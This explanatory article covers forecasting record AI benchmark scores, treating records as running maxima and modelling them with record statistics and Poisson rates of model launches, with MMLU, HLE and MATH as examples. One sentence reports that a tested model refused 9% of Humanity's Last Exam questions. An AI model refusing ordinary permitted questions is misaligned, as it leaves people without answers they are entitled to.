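# Forecasting Record Scores on AI Benchmarks: Flat Stretches, Jumps and the Rate of Publication

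## What is a record benchmark score, and why does it move in steps?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed method of grading the answers. Researchers run an AI system on the problems and publish the share it gets right, which lets others compare systems from different groups and years. The record score, also called the state of the art (SOTA), is the best eligible score reported on the benchmark by a given date. Forecasters have been predicting record scores since at least 2021 to estimate how much AI will improve and by when.

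A record score stays at one value until somebody publishes a better result, and on that day it jumps. Temperatures and share prices, by contrast, drift up and down. Forecasters therefore have to take seriously the chance that next month's record will be exactly the same as today's, an outcome that hardly matters in most other forecasting.

### From single results to a running maximum

Call any published result on a benchmark an *attempt*, whether or not it beats what came before. An attempt is eligible if it meets the conditions that the keeper of the record has set, for instance that the developers did not train the model on the test questions. Write sᵢ for the score of attempt i and tᵢ for the date on which its authors reported it. The record at time t is then

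M(t) = max { sᵢ : attempt i is eligible and tᵢ ≤ t }.

A record benchmark score is a *running maximum*, the highest value so far in a series. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls this the "frontier envelope". The record stays level or rises as new results arrive, because a later result does not remove an earlier one. It can fall only if a result is corrected or withdrawn.

A new attempt with score s changes M(t) only if s is higher than its current value. Such an attempt is a *record*, and the *jump* is the difference between s and the old value. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the exam benchmark MMLU, reports scores of 25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9% for four sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each tested with a few worked examples in the prompt. Only the last score enters the record, so someone who saw only the record could not tell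 that the other three attempts took place. A flat year in M(t) likewise looks the same whether nobody tried the benchmark or twenty groups tried and fell short.

M(t) rises only when a laboratory publishes a higher score, even if it measured that score months earlier. Not every new model is tested on every benchmark, either. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that several rows of Anthropic's November 2026 comparison with competitors had no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although Google had announced Carbon less than two weeks before.

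### MMLU from 2020 to 2023

MMLU contains nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to international law. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. In the "few-shot" version, the prompt contains the name of the subject, up to five example questions with their answers, and then the question to be answered. Four results from the benchmark's early years serve as a worked example.

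| Date reported | Model | Few-shot score | Rise since previous row | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 43.9% | | |
| 8 December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 60.0% | 16.1 points | 457 |
| 29 March 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 67.5% | 7.5 points | 111 |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.4% | 18.9 points | 350 |

The few-shot record in this table stayed at 43.9% from 1 January to 7 December 2021, then rose to 60.0% on 8 December.

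Over a few weeks, a curve that climbs every day will usually give the wrong record, because the record rises on only a few days a year. A straight line through the GPT-3 and Gopher results rises by about 1.1 points a month. Extended forward, it gives 62.9% for 1 March 2022, when the record was still 60.0%, and 64.0% for 1 April, when Chinchilla had already raised the record to 67.5%. The line was too high before the jump and too low after it. Smooth curves can still be useful over several years. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits straight lines and two kinds of S-shaped curve to the running maximum of each benchmark to describe how benchmarks saturate.

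The table simplifies the history. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, gives the model's score as 67.6%, while the benchmark's public leaderboard had 67.5%. More seriously, the last row omits at least one intermediate step. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% in October 2022, so GPT-4 raised the record by at most 11.2 points, not 18.9.

The size of the first jump also depends on which results the series includes. The leaderboard had a version of GPT-3 at 53.9% after fine-tuning, meaning extra training for the task. Gopher improved the record by 6.1 points if fine-tuned models count, and by 16.1 points if only few-shot results do. Either series is valid, but a forecaster has to know which one the question is about before computing a base rate.

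The MMLU record has little room left to rise. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models were already above 90% by January 2025. Phan and colleagues built their own benchmark because they could no longer learn much about the strongest systems from scores so close to the maximum.

### Humanity's Last Exam from 2025 to 2026

That benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly a thousand specialists. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest call for a short exact answer, which a second AI model compares with the official one. Scores started low partly by design, because Phan and colleagues tested each candidate question on several leading models and discarded those that the models could answer. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

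The record has since risen from 8% to 74.2% in 22 months. The table below lists dated scores from that period. Other records were very probably set between these dates, so the gaps between rows are not single jumps.

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | Full question set |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy (xAI) | 50.7% | None listed |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 64.7% | With tools |
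| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 74.2% | With tools |

The test conditions differ enough between rows to matter. Even the starting value depends on which set of questions is used. In the original paper, o1 had the best score on the full set, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, which exclude the roughly 14% that need an image. The July 2025 figure comes from AI Stats, which collects published scores, and the site lists no test conditions for it.

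Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026. A web summary of the model's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that it scored 56.8% on the exam unaided and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. To keep the model from looking up the answers, the testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam. They also had another model check the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong where they confirmed a leak. A record-keeper who switched from unaided to tool-assisted scores that month would have recorded a jump of 7.9 points without any change in the model.

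The latest value, 74.2%, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November. It is 9.5 points above April's tool-assisted score. This is the fairest comparison in the table, though any record set between those dates would split the rise into smaller jumps. Fable 5.2 also scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that the benchmark's makers launched in September 2026. That score belongs to a different series, and mixing the two would overstate progress by six points.

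Many attempts in these months did not raise the record. With all conditions pooled, the record was at least 50.7% from July 2025 onward, so GPT-5.2 Pro's 50% in December, Kimi K2.5's 50.2% in January 2026 and Muse Spark's 50.4% in April, all from the AI Stats list, did not change it. An independent test of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, did not set a record either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 53% and refused 9% of the questions. Even if it had answered all of those correctly, it would have scored 62%, less than Mythos Preview had scored with tools two months earlier.

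The attempts a forecaster sees depend on where they look. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) warns that one benchmark may have several leaderboards with different test set-ups and scoring criteria, and that many are not updated regularly and may omit new models. If the entries on an incomplete list are correct and eligible, its maximum may be lower than the true record but cannot be higher.

### The forecasting question and its two unknowns

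Forecasting questions about records usually take the form "What will be the highest score reported on this benchmark by date D?" In the notation above, the answer is M(D), where D is the *closing date*. The *horizon* is the time from the forecast to the closing date. Some questions use a threshold instead, such as whether the record on HLE would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which Phan and colleagues thought plausible when they published the exam. Only results reported by the closing date count, so one that appears just before it can decide the question, as a late-June result did on the mathematics benchmark MATH in 2022.

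*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) splits the problem into when the next record will come and how large the improvement will be. M(D) is today's value plus all the improvements made before the closing date, so it stays the same if no record falls. The split is useful because the two parts draw on different evidence. The timing depends on how often laboratories publish and how often a publication beats the record, while the size depends on how much better the new system is. A forecaster can therefore be quite sure that a large improvement is coming and still expect no change before a closing date a few days away.

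A benchmark rarely has much history from which to learn either part. Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021, and no benchmark had more than 13.

The simplest forecast is the *no-change forecast*, which predicts that the record on the closing date will equal today's. Erdil and Sevilla use it as the baseline that a more sophisticated method has to beat. On 1 January 2022, the no-change forecast for few-shot MMLU was 60.0%. It was exactly right for 1 March, 59 days later, but 7.5 points too low for 1 April, 90 days after the forecast.

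A forecast of a record score needs to give the current record its own probability, because the record may not change. Suppose that in early December 2026 a forecaster gives a 60% chance that nobody beats the record of 74.2% on HLE by the end of the month. The probability of 0.6 on the single value 74.2% is called a *point mass*. The other 0.4 is spread over higher scores, depending on the likely size of the jump, and lower scores get none because a record can't fall. A bell curve centred on 74.2% would fit poorly because it would put half its probability on those impossible lower scores and almost none on exactly 74.2%, the value the forecaster thinks most likely.

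Forecasters often state such beliefs as percentiles. If the 90th percentile is 79%, the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the record ends at 79% or lower. In the example, the point mass makes every percentile up to the 60th equal to 74.2%, including the median, which is the 50th percentile. Entering the same value for several percentiles on a form is therefore correct here.

Percentage points are a misleading way to measure jumps near the ends of the range. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a system's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Erdil and Sevilla therefore measure scores in *log-odds*, log(p/(1−p)) for a score p between 0 and 1, with the natural logarithm. On that scale, the step from 50% to 55% is 0.20 and the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75.

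Log-odds also keep a forecast between 0% and 100%. The rise on HLE from 64.7% to 74.2% was 9.5 points, or 0.45 in log-odds. Three more rises of 9.5 points would take the record to an impossible 102.7%, while three more rises of 0.45 in log-odds would take it to about 92%.

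## How often do records fall when results keep coming?

The simplest model of a benchmark record treats each attempt as an independent draw from one fixed distribution of scores. Nobody improves in this model, so a record falls only when a group gets a better draw than every group before it. AI benchmarks don't work this way, but the model is still the place to start because it gives the probability of a new record from the number of attempts alone, and the ways it fails show what a forecaster has to add.

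### Records from a fixed distribution

Suppose groups have published n scores on a benchmark, with no ties. If all the scores came from the same distribution, the newest is as likely as any other to be the highest, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. The second score has a 50% chance of setting a record, the tenth 10% and the hundredth 1%. This holds for any continuous distribution, because only the order of the scores matters.

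Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in n attempts:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

The first attempt counts as a record because it has nothing to beat. In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, Glick (1978) gives an average of 5.2 records for 100 attempts and 7.5 for 1,000, and remarks that even mathematicians and statisticians guess much too high. A million attempts produce an average of only 14.4 records.

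The formula works well where nothing improves. Glick counted the record highs and lows in 65 years of Vancouver precipitation figures, with a separate series for each calendar month, reading each series forwards and backwards. The 48 counts averaged 4.77 records, against 4.76 from the formula. Glick also reports that two statisticians, Foster and Stuart, had found records to be much more common in annual British track and field competitions than in Oxford's annual rainfall. More records than the formula predicts are a sign that the attempts are getting better.

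Records from a fixed distribution are also independent of one another, as Wergen (2012) explains in the review *Records in stochastic processes*. Attempt 41 has a 1/41 chance of setting a record whether or not attempt 40 set one. A forecaster who expects a third record because two fell in a week must therefore believe that something about the attempts has changed.

### The share rule

Forecasters usually want to know whether any of the results due before the closing date will beat the record. Suppose that n attempts exist and k more are due. The best of all n + k attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, and the record changes exactly when that best score is among the k new ones. The chance of a new record is therefore

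k/(n + k),

which is the new attempts' share of the total. With 40 past attempts and 10 due before the closing date, the chance is 10/50, or 20%. The other 80% goes to the no-change forecast.

If there are 40 results so far and ten more arrive each month, the monthly chance of a new record shrinks because each new result has more earlier ones to beat. The chance is 20% in the first month, 17% in the second and 6% in the twelfth. The chance that the current record survives the whole year is 40/160, or 25%.

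The share rule uses only the number of attempts. A forecaster who has also seen the scores can do better, because a very high record is harder to beat. Let q be the chance that a single new attempt beats the record. The chance that at least one of k new attempts beats it is then 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. After 40 attempts, q is typically around 1/40, but it varies a good deal with luck. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that after a large number K of attempts, q is close to ε/K, where ε is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. A record is an outlier when ε is small.

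| Chance that one new attempt beats the record (q) | Chance that at least one of 10 does |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 2.5% | 22% |
| 5% | 40% |

The share rule's 20% is an average over all the scores the record might be after 40 attempts. If the present record is far above the other 39 scores, q is probably small and 20% is too high. But this reasoning assumes a fixed distribution. On an AI benchmark, a score far above the rest may come from the first model of a new generation, in which case the next few attempts are likely to be strong too.

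In 2022, Sevilla and Lindbloom built a Bayesian model for cases where a forecaster has the history of the record but not the failed attempts. It assumes one attempt per period, with scores drawn from a distribution whose shape is known but whose mean and spread are not. The likelihood of the whole history is a product with one term for each period. That term is F(r), the probability that a draw falls below r, if the record r stood, and the probability density at the new value if the record was broken. This likelihood is used to infer which means and spreads are plausible, so periods without a new record also help to estimate them.

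Sevilla and Lindbloom tried the method on simulated draws from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The fitted model gave the record about a 17% chance of passing 13 within a set time, while the true mean and standard deviation gave about 7%. The estimates differ because the fitted model is uncertain about the two parameters, and a history of records also fits distributions with a longer upper tail.

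Forecasts of records also depend on the choice of distribution. Erdil and Sevilla point out that Sevilla and Lindbloom's athletics forecasts assume that raw results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve common in the study of extremes. In Erdil and Sevilla's data on speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, the logarithms of the times fit that curve better than the raw times do. They suggest that the athletics forecasts may need revising.

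### How long a record lasts

The share rule also implies that a record set at attempt m still stands after attempt n with probability m/n. A record from attempt 40 therefore has a 50% chance of surviving past attempt 80 and a 10% chance of surviving past attempt 400.

These survival chances fall so slowly that the average wait for the next record is infinite, so forecasters should instead give the chance of a record by a particular date. The average is finite when looking backward, however. Krug (2007), in *Records in a changing world*, notes that the record before a late one came, on average, about halfway through the series up to that point.

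The attempt number at which a record is set grows by a factor of about e, or 2.72, from one record to the next. Erdil and Sevilla give the example of a record in the top 10% of the distribution, which takes about 10 attempts to beat. The new record is on average in the top 5%, so beating it takes about 20. Doubling slightly understates the typical growth, because some new records land very near the top of the distribution and last far longer.

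The exact factor follows from the survival chance m/n. Write Nᵢ for the number of the attempt that sets record i.

1. The ratio Nᵢ₊₁/Nᵢ exceeds x with probability close to 1/x.
2. Its natural logarithm therefore exceeds y with probability close to e⁻ʸ, which is an exponential distribution with mean 1.
3. So each new record adds about 1, on average, to the logarithm of the attempt number.
4. These additions are nearly independent, so over many records their average settles at 1. Then ln Nᵢ grows like i, and the i-th root of Nᵢ tends to e.

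Glick credits the theorem to Alfréd Rényi. Erdil and Sevilla prove it in an appendix by showing that the variance of ln Nᵢ grows only in proportion to i, so chance fluctuations become small relative to i.

The waits between records lengthen at the same pace. Glick lists a median wait of 4 attempts after the second record, 26 after the fourth, 183 after the sixth and 1,316 after the eighth. Individual waits vary widely around these medians. A formula that Glick takes from Shorrock implies that, even late in a series, about 31% of waits are shorter than the one before. One quick record is therefore weak evidence that the distribution has changed.

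### When attempts multiply or improve

In AI research both the number of attempts and their quality tend to rise. Either is enough to stop records from becoming rarer.

Take the number of attempts first, and suppose that the cumulative total grows by a factor g in each period. New attempts then make up (g − 1)/g of the total, so by the share rule the chance of a record in each period is

1 − 1/g.

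Going from 40 attempts to 50 in a month means g = 1.25 and a 20% chance of a new record, as before. But if the total keeps growing by 25% a month, the chance stays at 20% instead of dropping to 6% by the twelfth month. If the total doubles every month, the chance is 50%.

Yang proposed this model in 1975 to explain why Olympic records fall so often. A growing world population supplies more athletes, and therefore more draws. Krug reports that Yang estimated population growth of about 8% between Games. That gives each event a 7.4% chance of a record per Games, or one record about every 54 years. Olympic records fell much more often, so Yang concluded that population growth alone did not explain them.

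In *Records from improving populations* (1985), Ballerini and Resnick studied the other case, in which attempts improve over time. In their model, the expected score rises by a fixed amount c with each attempt, while the random scatter around it keeps the same shape. They proved that if the scatter has a finite mean, the chance that a new attempt sets a record settles at a constant level. Old attempts fall further behind, so a new attempt in effect competes only with recent ones.

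The constant is easy to calculate if the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution. Let b be the scale of that distribution, which measures how widely scores scatter. The share rule still holds, except that older attempts now count for less. The newest attempt has weight 1, the one before it e^(−c/b), the one before that e^(−2c/b), and so on. In a long series, the newest attempt's share of the total weight is

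1 − e^(−c/b).

Even slow improvement makes new records much more likely. If c is a tenth of b, the improvement from one attempt to the next is hard to see among the scatter, but in the long run each new attempt still has a 9.5% chance of setting a record. With 40 past attempts and 10 to come, the weighted share of the new ones is 64%, compared with 20% when nothing improves. The ordinary share rule can therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a record on a benchmark where models are improving.

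The two formulas are the same if g = e^(c/b), so in the Gumbel case a forecaster cannot tell from the dates of records alone whether attempts became more numerous or better. The forecaster also needs a separate count of attempts, just as Yang had a separate estimate of population growth.

### What real records look like

Erdil and Sevilla find that the gaps between records in both speedrunning and machine learning stay constant or at most lengthen slowly. If records came from a fixed distribution sampled at a constant rate, each gap should be about e times as long as the last, so they reject that model. They consider the mismatch so obvious from the plotted series that it needs no statistical test.

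Erdil and Sevilla's speedrunning data cover 25 categories, each with at least 50 world records. By the formula ln n + 0.58, a fixed distribution would need about 3 × 10²¹ runs to produce 50 records on average. They chose popular games with many records, but even with that selection, a fixed distribution could not account for so many.

Their machine-learning evidence is weaker. The 435 benchmarks averaged only 3.6 improvements each, or 4.6 records including the first result. About 54 attempts from a fixed distribution would produce as many records, and a leaderboard could plausibly receive that many attempts. The argument therefore depends on the gaps between records, and a benchmark with three or four improvements has only three or four gaps. The three waits in the earlier MMLU table do not lengthen, but they vary too much to be strong evidence. The pattern is persuasive only when it recurs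 across many benchmarks, and Erdil and Sevilla judged it by eye.

Jones offers a way to keep the fixed distribution by treating each idea as a recipe, a combination of ingredients that researchers already know. N ingredients make 2ᴺ possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number of draws. By the growth formula above, with g = 2, each new ingredient has about a 50% chance of setting a record. If researchers add ingredients at a steady pace, records also arrive at a steady pace. The model makes the impossible number of speedruns less strange too, since 72 techniques that players can use or leave out have more than 3 × 10²¹ combinations.

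Nobody can test that many combinations one by one. Jones replies that researchers may discard bad ideas quickly, much as chess grandmasters find good moves without checking every line of play. That is plausible, but if researchers do work this way, the number of draws is very hard to measure.

In Jones's full model, the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so records come faster and faster. As evidence, Jones notes that US inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Jones grants that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent. A patent is also only a loose equivalent of a benchmark record.

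Acceleration has some broader support. In *On the records*, Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) compared records in sports, games, biological evolution and technology, and found that only technological records tend to speed up. They also studied elite marathon running in detail, and concluded that record data alone can hide much of the process that produces the records.

Erdil and Sevilla do not accept Jones's repair. They argue that anyone free to choose both the upper tail of the distribution and the sampling rate can reproduce any series of records, so a good fit explains nothing. This objection is right about explanations made after the fact, but it is weaker against a forecaster who counts the attempts independently, because the count then determines the sampling rate. If the total number of attempts grew by 25% a month for a year and records fell in most months, more attempts alone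 would be an unlikely explanation, and the forecaster would have good reason to believe the attempts were improving.

In their own forecasts of speedrunning records, Erdil and Sevilla avoid the question of where records come from and extrapolate the gaps directly. For each category they fit

log(gap before the next record) = ζ + γ × (number of records so far) + random error.

Sampling a fixed distribution at a constant rate would make γ about 1, while gaps with no trend would make it 0. If the estimated γ is positive, they simulate future gaps from the fitted line. Otherwise they draw gaps at random from the category's past, because they do not believe that gaps keep shrinking exponentially. They use this method only for categories with around 15 or more records. The machine-learning benchmarks in their data have too short a history for that, so a forecaster of benchmark scores would have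 to use information from other benchmarks.

In a 2021 analysis of speedrunning, Sevilla first tried to predict record times from the calendar date and could not beat the no-change forecast. Using the number of previous records instead gave a much closer fit, and it beat the no-change forecast when predicting the last record in each category. This method predicts how good the next record will be, but not when it will come.

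Sevilla guessed that the number of past records is a proxy for the total number of runs players have made, which would be the better variable if anyone could measure it. The speedrunning site counts submitted runs, but many players submit only their personal bests.

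## How does the rate of publication set the chance of no change?

The formulas for records depend on the number of attempts made before the closing date. A forecaster can't know this number in advance, but can usually estimate how often relevant papers or models appear. A Poisson process turns this average rate into a probability for each possible number of attempts, including zero.

### From a rate to a probability

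A *Poisson process* is a model of events that happen at random times, independently of one another, at a given average rate. Suppose relevant papers appear at a rate of r a year and the horizon is h years. Cut the horizon into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rh/n of containing a paper, so the chance that every slice is empty is about (1 − rh/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

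P(no papers) = exp(−rh).

The chance of exactly k papers is exp(−rh) × (rh)ᵏ/k!.

Most papers leave a given record alone, because their authors either skip the benchmark or fall short on it. Let q now stand for the fraction of relevant papers that report an eligible score above today's record. If k papers appear, the chance that none of them beats the record is (1 − q)ᵏ. Averaging this over all values of k gives

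P(no change) = exp(−rh) × exp(rh(1 − q)) = exp(−rqh).

Mathematicians call this step *thinning*. Removing papers at random from a Poisson process leaves another Poisson process with a lower rate, here rq. An average of ten papers a year, each with a one-in-five chance of beating the record, therefore gives the same chance of no change as an average of two papers a year that always beat it. Over one year, that chance is 14%.

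Only today's record matters for q. The no-change forecast fails as soon as any paper beats that record, no matter how hard the new one is to beat.

### Steinhardt's forecast for MATH

In July 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, used a Poisson process to forecast the record on MATH, a set of difficult high-school mathematics problems, as of 30 June 2023. Google's model Minerva had just raised the record to 50.3%. Models have since nearly solved MATH, but the forecast is still a good example of the method because Steinhardt wrote down each step.

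He began by listing the language models since the start of 2019 that had reached the state of the art across a broad range of tasks. There were six: GPT-2 (February 2019), GPT-3 (March 2020), UnifiedQA (May 2020), Gopher (December 2021), Chinchilla (March 2022) and PaLM (April 2022). Six papers in about three and a half years is 1.7 a year. Papers aimed specifically at mathematics were harder to count, since it was unclear which ones were large enough to matter, and he guessed 1.1 a year. The two rates give these chances for the following year:

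| Number of papers | General language models (1.7 a year) | Mathematics-specific (1.1 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 33% |
| One | 31% | 37% |
| Two | 26% | 20% |
| More than two | 25% | 10% |

If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of getting neither would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. Steinhardt thought this was too low, because a quiet year for language models would probably be quiet for mathematics too. Developers might also not test a new language model on MATH, or might leave out some of Minerva's methods and so fail to beat its score. He settled on about 12%.

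That last step was a judgement, but we can check it using thinning. A 12% chance of nothing corresponds to 2.1 successful papers a year, because exp(−2.1) is about 0.12. The two rates add up to 2.8 papers a year. If we ignore any link between the two kinds of paper, Steinhardt was in effect assuming that three out of four papers would bring significant progress. This value of q is high but plausible for a benchmark on which a new method had just worked very well.

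He used "no significant progress" to mean a gain of between 0 and 5 points, so his 12% includes small new records. His probability for a record of exactly 50.3% must have been lower.

For the remaining 88% he also had to estimate the size of the gain. His research group listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as choosing better among many sampled answers and training on more mathematical text. If a large organisation tried, Steinhardt expected a gain of 14 points at the 25th percentile, 21 at the 50th and 28 at the 80th. He compared this with the trend since March 2021, when the record was 6.9%, which he put at roughly 2.9 points a month. At that rate the record would reach 85.1% by the closing date, and at 60% of that rate, which he thought more likely, it would reach 71%. As a further check, he considered calculation errors, which made up about 30% of Minerva's remaining mistakes, so fixing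 them would add about 15 points.

Steinhardt combined these estimates by intuition, then moved the result towards the median crowd forecast of 74% on the website Metaculus.

| Percentile | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | | 55% |
| 12th | 55% | |
| 33rd | 63% | 66% |
| 50th | 71% | 73% |
| 80th | 80% | 84% |
| 90th | 89% | 90% |

The forecaster used the publication rate to set the low end of his first forecast. He estimated a 12% chance of little progress, so he put the 12th percentile at a score of 55%. He then moved his forecast towards the crowd's, which reduced that chance to 10%. The actual record fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast.

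He forecast MMLU in the same exercise. He expected most gains there to come from better general models, so he used the 18% chance of no new language-model paper directly. If none appeared, he thought the record would probably stay between 67.5%, its value at the time, and 74.2%, his estimate for a model that combined Chinchilla's general knowledge with Minerva's skill in science and mathematics. He therefore set his 18th percentile at 74%, and his median was 82%.

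### Why the rate matters most at short horizons

Steinhardt needed a forecast for about a year ahead. At the same rate of 1.7 papers a year, the chance of no change is very different over other horizons. The middle column below treats the rate as known and assumes that every paper would beat the record. The right-hand column allows for uncertainty about the rate, as explained later.

| Horizon | No change, rate known | No change, rate estimated from six papers |
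|---|---|---|
| One week | 97% | 97% |
| One month | 87% | 87% |
| Three months | 65% | 66% |
| One year | 18% | 22% |
| Two years | 3% | 7% |

In a one-month forecast, every percentile up to the 87th equals today's record, so doubling the expected size of the next jump would change only the top 13% of the forecast. In a one-year forecast, a new record is more likely than not, so most percentiles depend on how large the jumps are. For a one-month question, finding out what is due for publication is therefore more useful than refining the estimate of jump size.

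Over short horizons, when rqh is small, the chance of a new record is close to rqh, so doubling the publication rate nearly doubles that chance. With two successful papers a year, the approximation gives 17% for one month, compared with an exact figure of 15%.

### Do papers arrive at random?

In a Poisson process, the gaps between events follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so long gaps and tight clusters are both normal. By Steinhardt's dates, the gaps between his six papers were 13, 2, 19, 3 and 1 months. Their mean is 7.6 months and their standard deviation is 8.0, which fits a Poisson process well. The longest gap takes up exactly half of the 38 months. This much unevenness is common in a Poisson process, where the longest of five gaps takes up at least half of the total 31% of the time.

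However, five gaps are far too few to confirm the model. A rising rate fits them about as well, since three of the six papers appeared in the eight months before the forecast. At a rate of three papers a year, the chance of a year with no such paper would be 5% instead of 18%. The papers also may not have been independent, because DeepMind produced both Gopher and Chinchilla, and its sister company Google produced PaLM.

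Even if the rate is constant, six papers do not determine it precisely. A forecaster can allow for this by weighting each possible rate according to how well it explains the count, and then averaging exp(−rh) over those rates. For n papers in T years, one standard version of this calculation gives

P(no papers in the next h years) = (T/(T + h))ⁿ.

With six papers in 3.5 years, the result for one year is (3.5/4.5)⁶, or 22%.

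The figure rises from 18% to 22% because low rates raise the chance of an empty year more than high rates reduce it. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.4 a year, which averages 1.7. The chance of an empty year is 37% at the lower rate and 9% at the higher one, averaging 23%. Over one month, the chance of no change falls in a nearly straight line as the rate rises across this range, so uncertainty about the rate makes almost no difference. Over two years, that uncertainty doubles the chance of no change.

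The correction depends on what the forecaster believed about the rate before counting. The formula above starts from a prior proportional to 1/r, which keeps the average estimate at 1.7. A forecaster who started by treating all rates as equally likely would use an exponent of 7 and get 17%. With so little data, 18% and 22% are both reasonable, and a longer list of papers would help more than a better formula. The time since the last record is also evidence about the rate, and it becomes important when a benchmark has been flat for a long time.

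### How often the leading laboratories release models

Leading laboratories now release models much more often than the groups on Steinhardt's list did. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record 11 model launches between 29 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, an average of one every 34 days. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list, among others, o3-pro on 10 June 2025, two open-weight models on 5 August, GPT-5-codex on 15 September and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November.

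The table below shows larger launches from the two companies in the year to November 2026. It leaves out small and cheap models.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (24th) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19th) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5th) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5th) |
| March 2026 | | GPT-5.4 (5th) |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (16th) | GPT-5.5 (23rd) |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (28th) | |
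| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (9th) | |
| July 2026 | | GPT-5.6 Sol (9th) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (1st) | |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (9th) | GPT-6.2 Astra (17th) |

Counting launches takes care because even official lists are incomplete. OpenAI's notes include a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant but not the launch of GPT-5.5, which has its own announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a feed that collects such entries, lists GPT-6.2 Astra twice, on 17 and 18 November, and includes an October update to GPT-6 but not that model's launch. Anthropic's notes omit April's limited release of Mythos Preview, so a forecaster who relied on them alone would have missed one of the year's most important attempts.

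Adding Mythos Preview, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 to the table brings the total to 16 launches in a year, more than nine times Steinhardt's rate. The whole field produces more launches than that. Google, for example, made Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available on 19 May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), and announced Gemini 4 Carbon that autumn.

A high launch rate does not by itself make a no-change forecast unreasonable, because q may be low. With 16 launches a year, the chances of no change are:

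| Share of launches that beat the record (q) | One month | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 67% | 20% |
| 25% | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| 50% | 51% | 14% | below 0.1% |

The first row is close to the forecast for 1.7 papers a year that always succeed. With all test conditions pooled, the HLE record rose at least twice in the 16 months after July 2025. That is at least 1.5 records a year, which suggests a q of about 10% or more.

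The value of q depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's release notes describe Claude Opus 5, launched in July 2026, as close to Fable 5 at half the price. A model that its developer presents as slightly weaker than an existing one is unlikely to set many records. But Anthropic described Fable 5 at its launch as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks tested. A launch like that can break many records on one day, so no-change forecasts for ten benchmarks will often fail together.

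Some launches have no effect on a particular record because the laboratory doesn't publish a score on that benchmark. If 60% of launches come with a score on the benchmark and 40% of those scores beat the record, q is 24%. Laboratories probably skip a benchmark more often when their score is poor, so the two percentages are hard to estimate separately. Dividing the number of past records by the number of past launches gives their product directly. Outside testers may also publish a missing score weeks later, and if it beats the record, the record changes that day rather than on launch day.

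### Deadlines, rivals and announced launches

Academic papers tend to appear around conference deadlines, so an annual average can mislead for a particular month. Suppose that half of the 1.7 papers a year arrive in two busy months. The chance of no paper is then 65% in a busy month and 92% in a quiet one, compared with 87% if papers are spread evenly over the year. The chance of no paper in a whole year is 18% in both cases. Deadlines matter most for specialised benchmarks, where university groups make most of the attempts. The large laboratories usually publish scores with their models, on dates they choose.

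Those dates are not completely random either. Anthropic's 11 launches had gaps of between 12 and 73 days, with a mean of 34 and a standard deviation of about 20. Gaps in a Poisson process would typically vary more. Ten gaps are weak evidence, but one would expect a company that plans its products to launch them on a somewhat regular schedule. If many laboratories act independently, their combined launches come close to a Poisson process even when each laboratory follows a fairly regular schedule.

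The launches may not be independent of one another. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and four pairs of launches in the table are eight days apart or less. Random timing would produce about two such pairs among 13 launches, so four suggest some clustering but could easily be chance.

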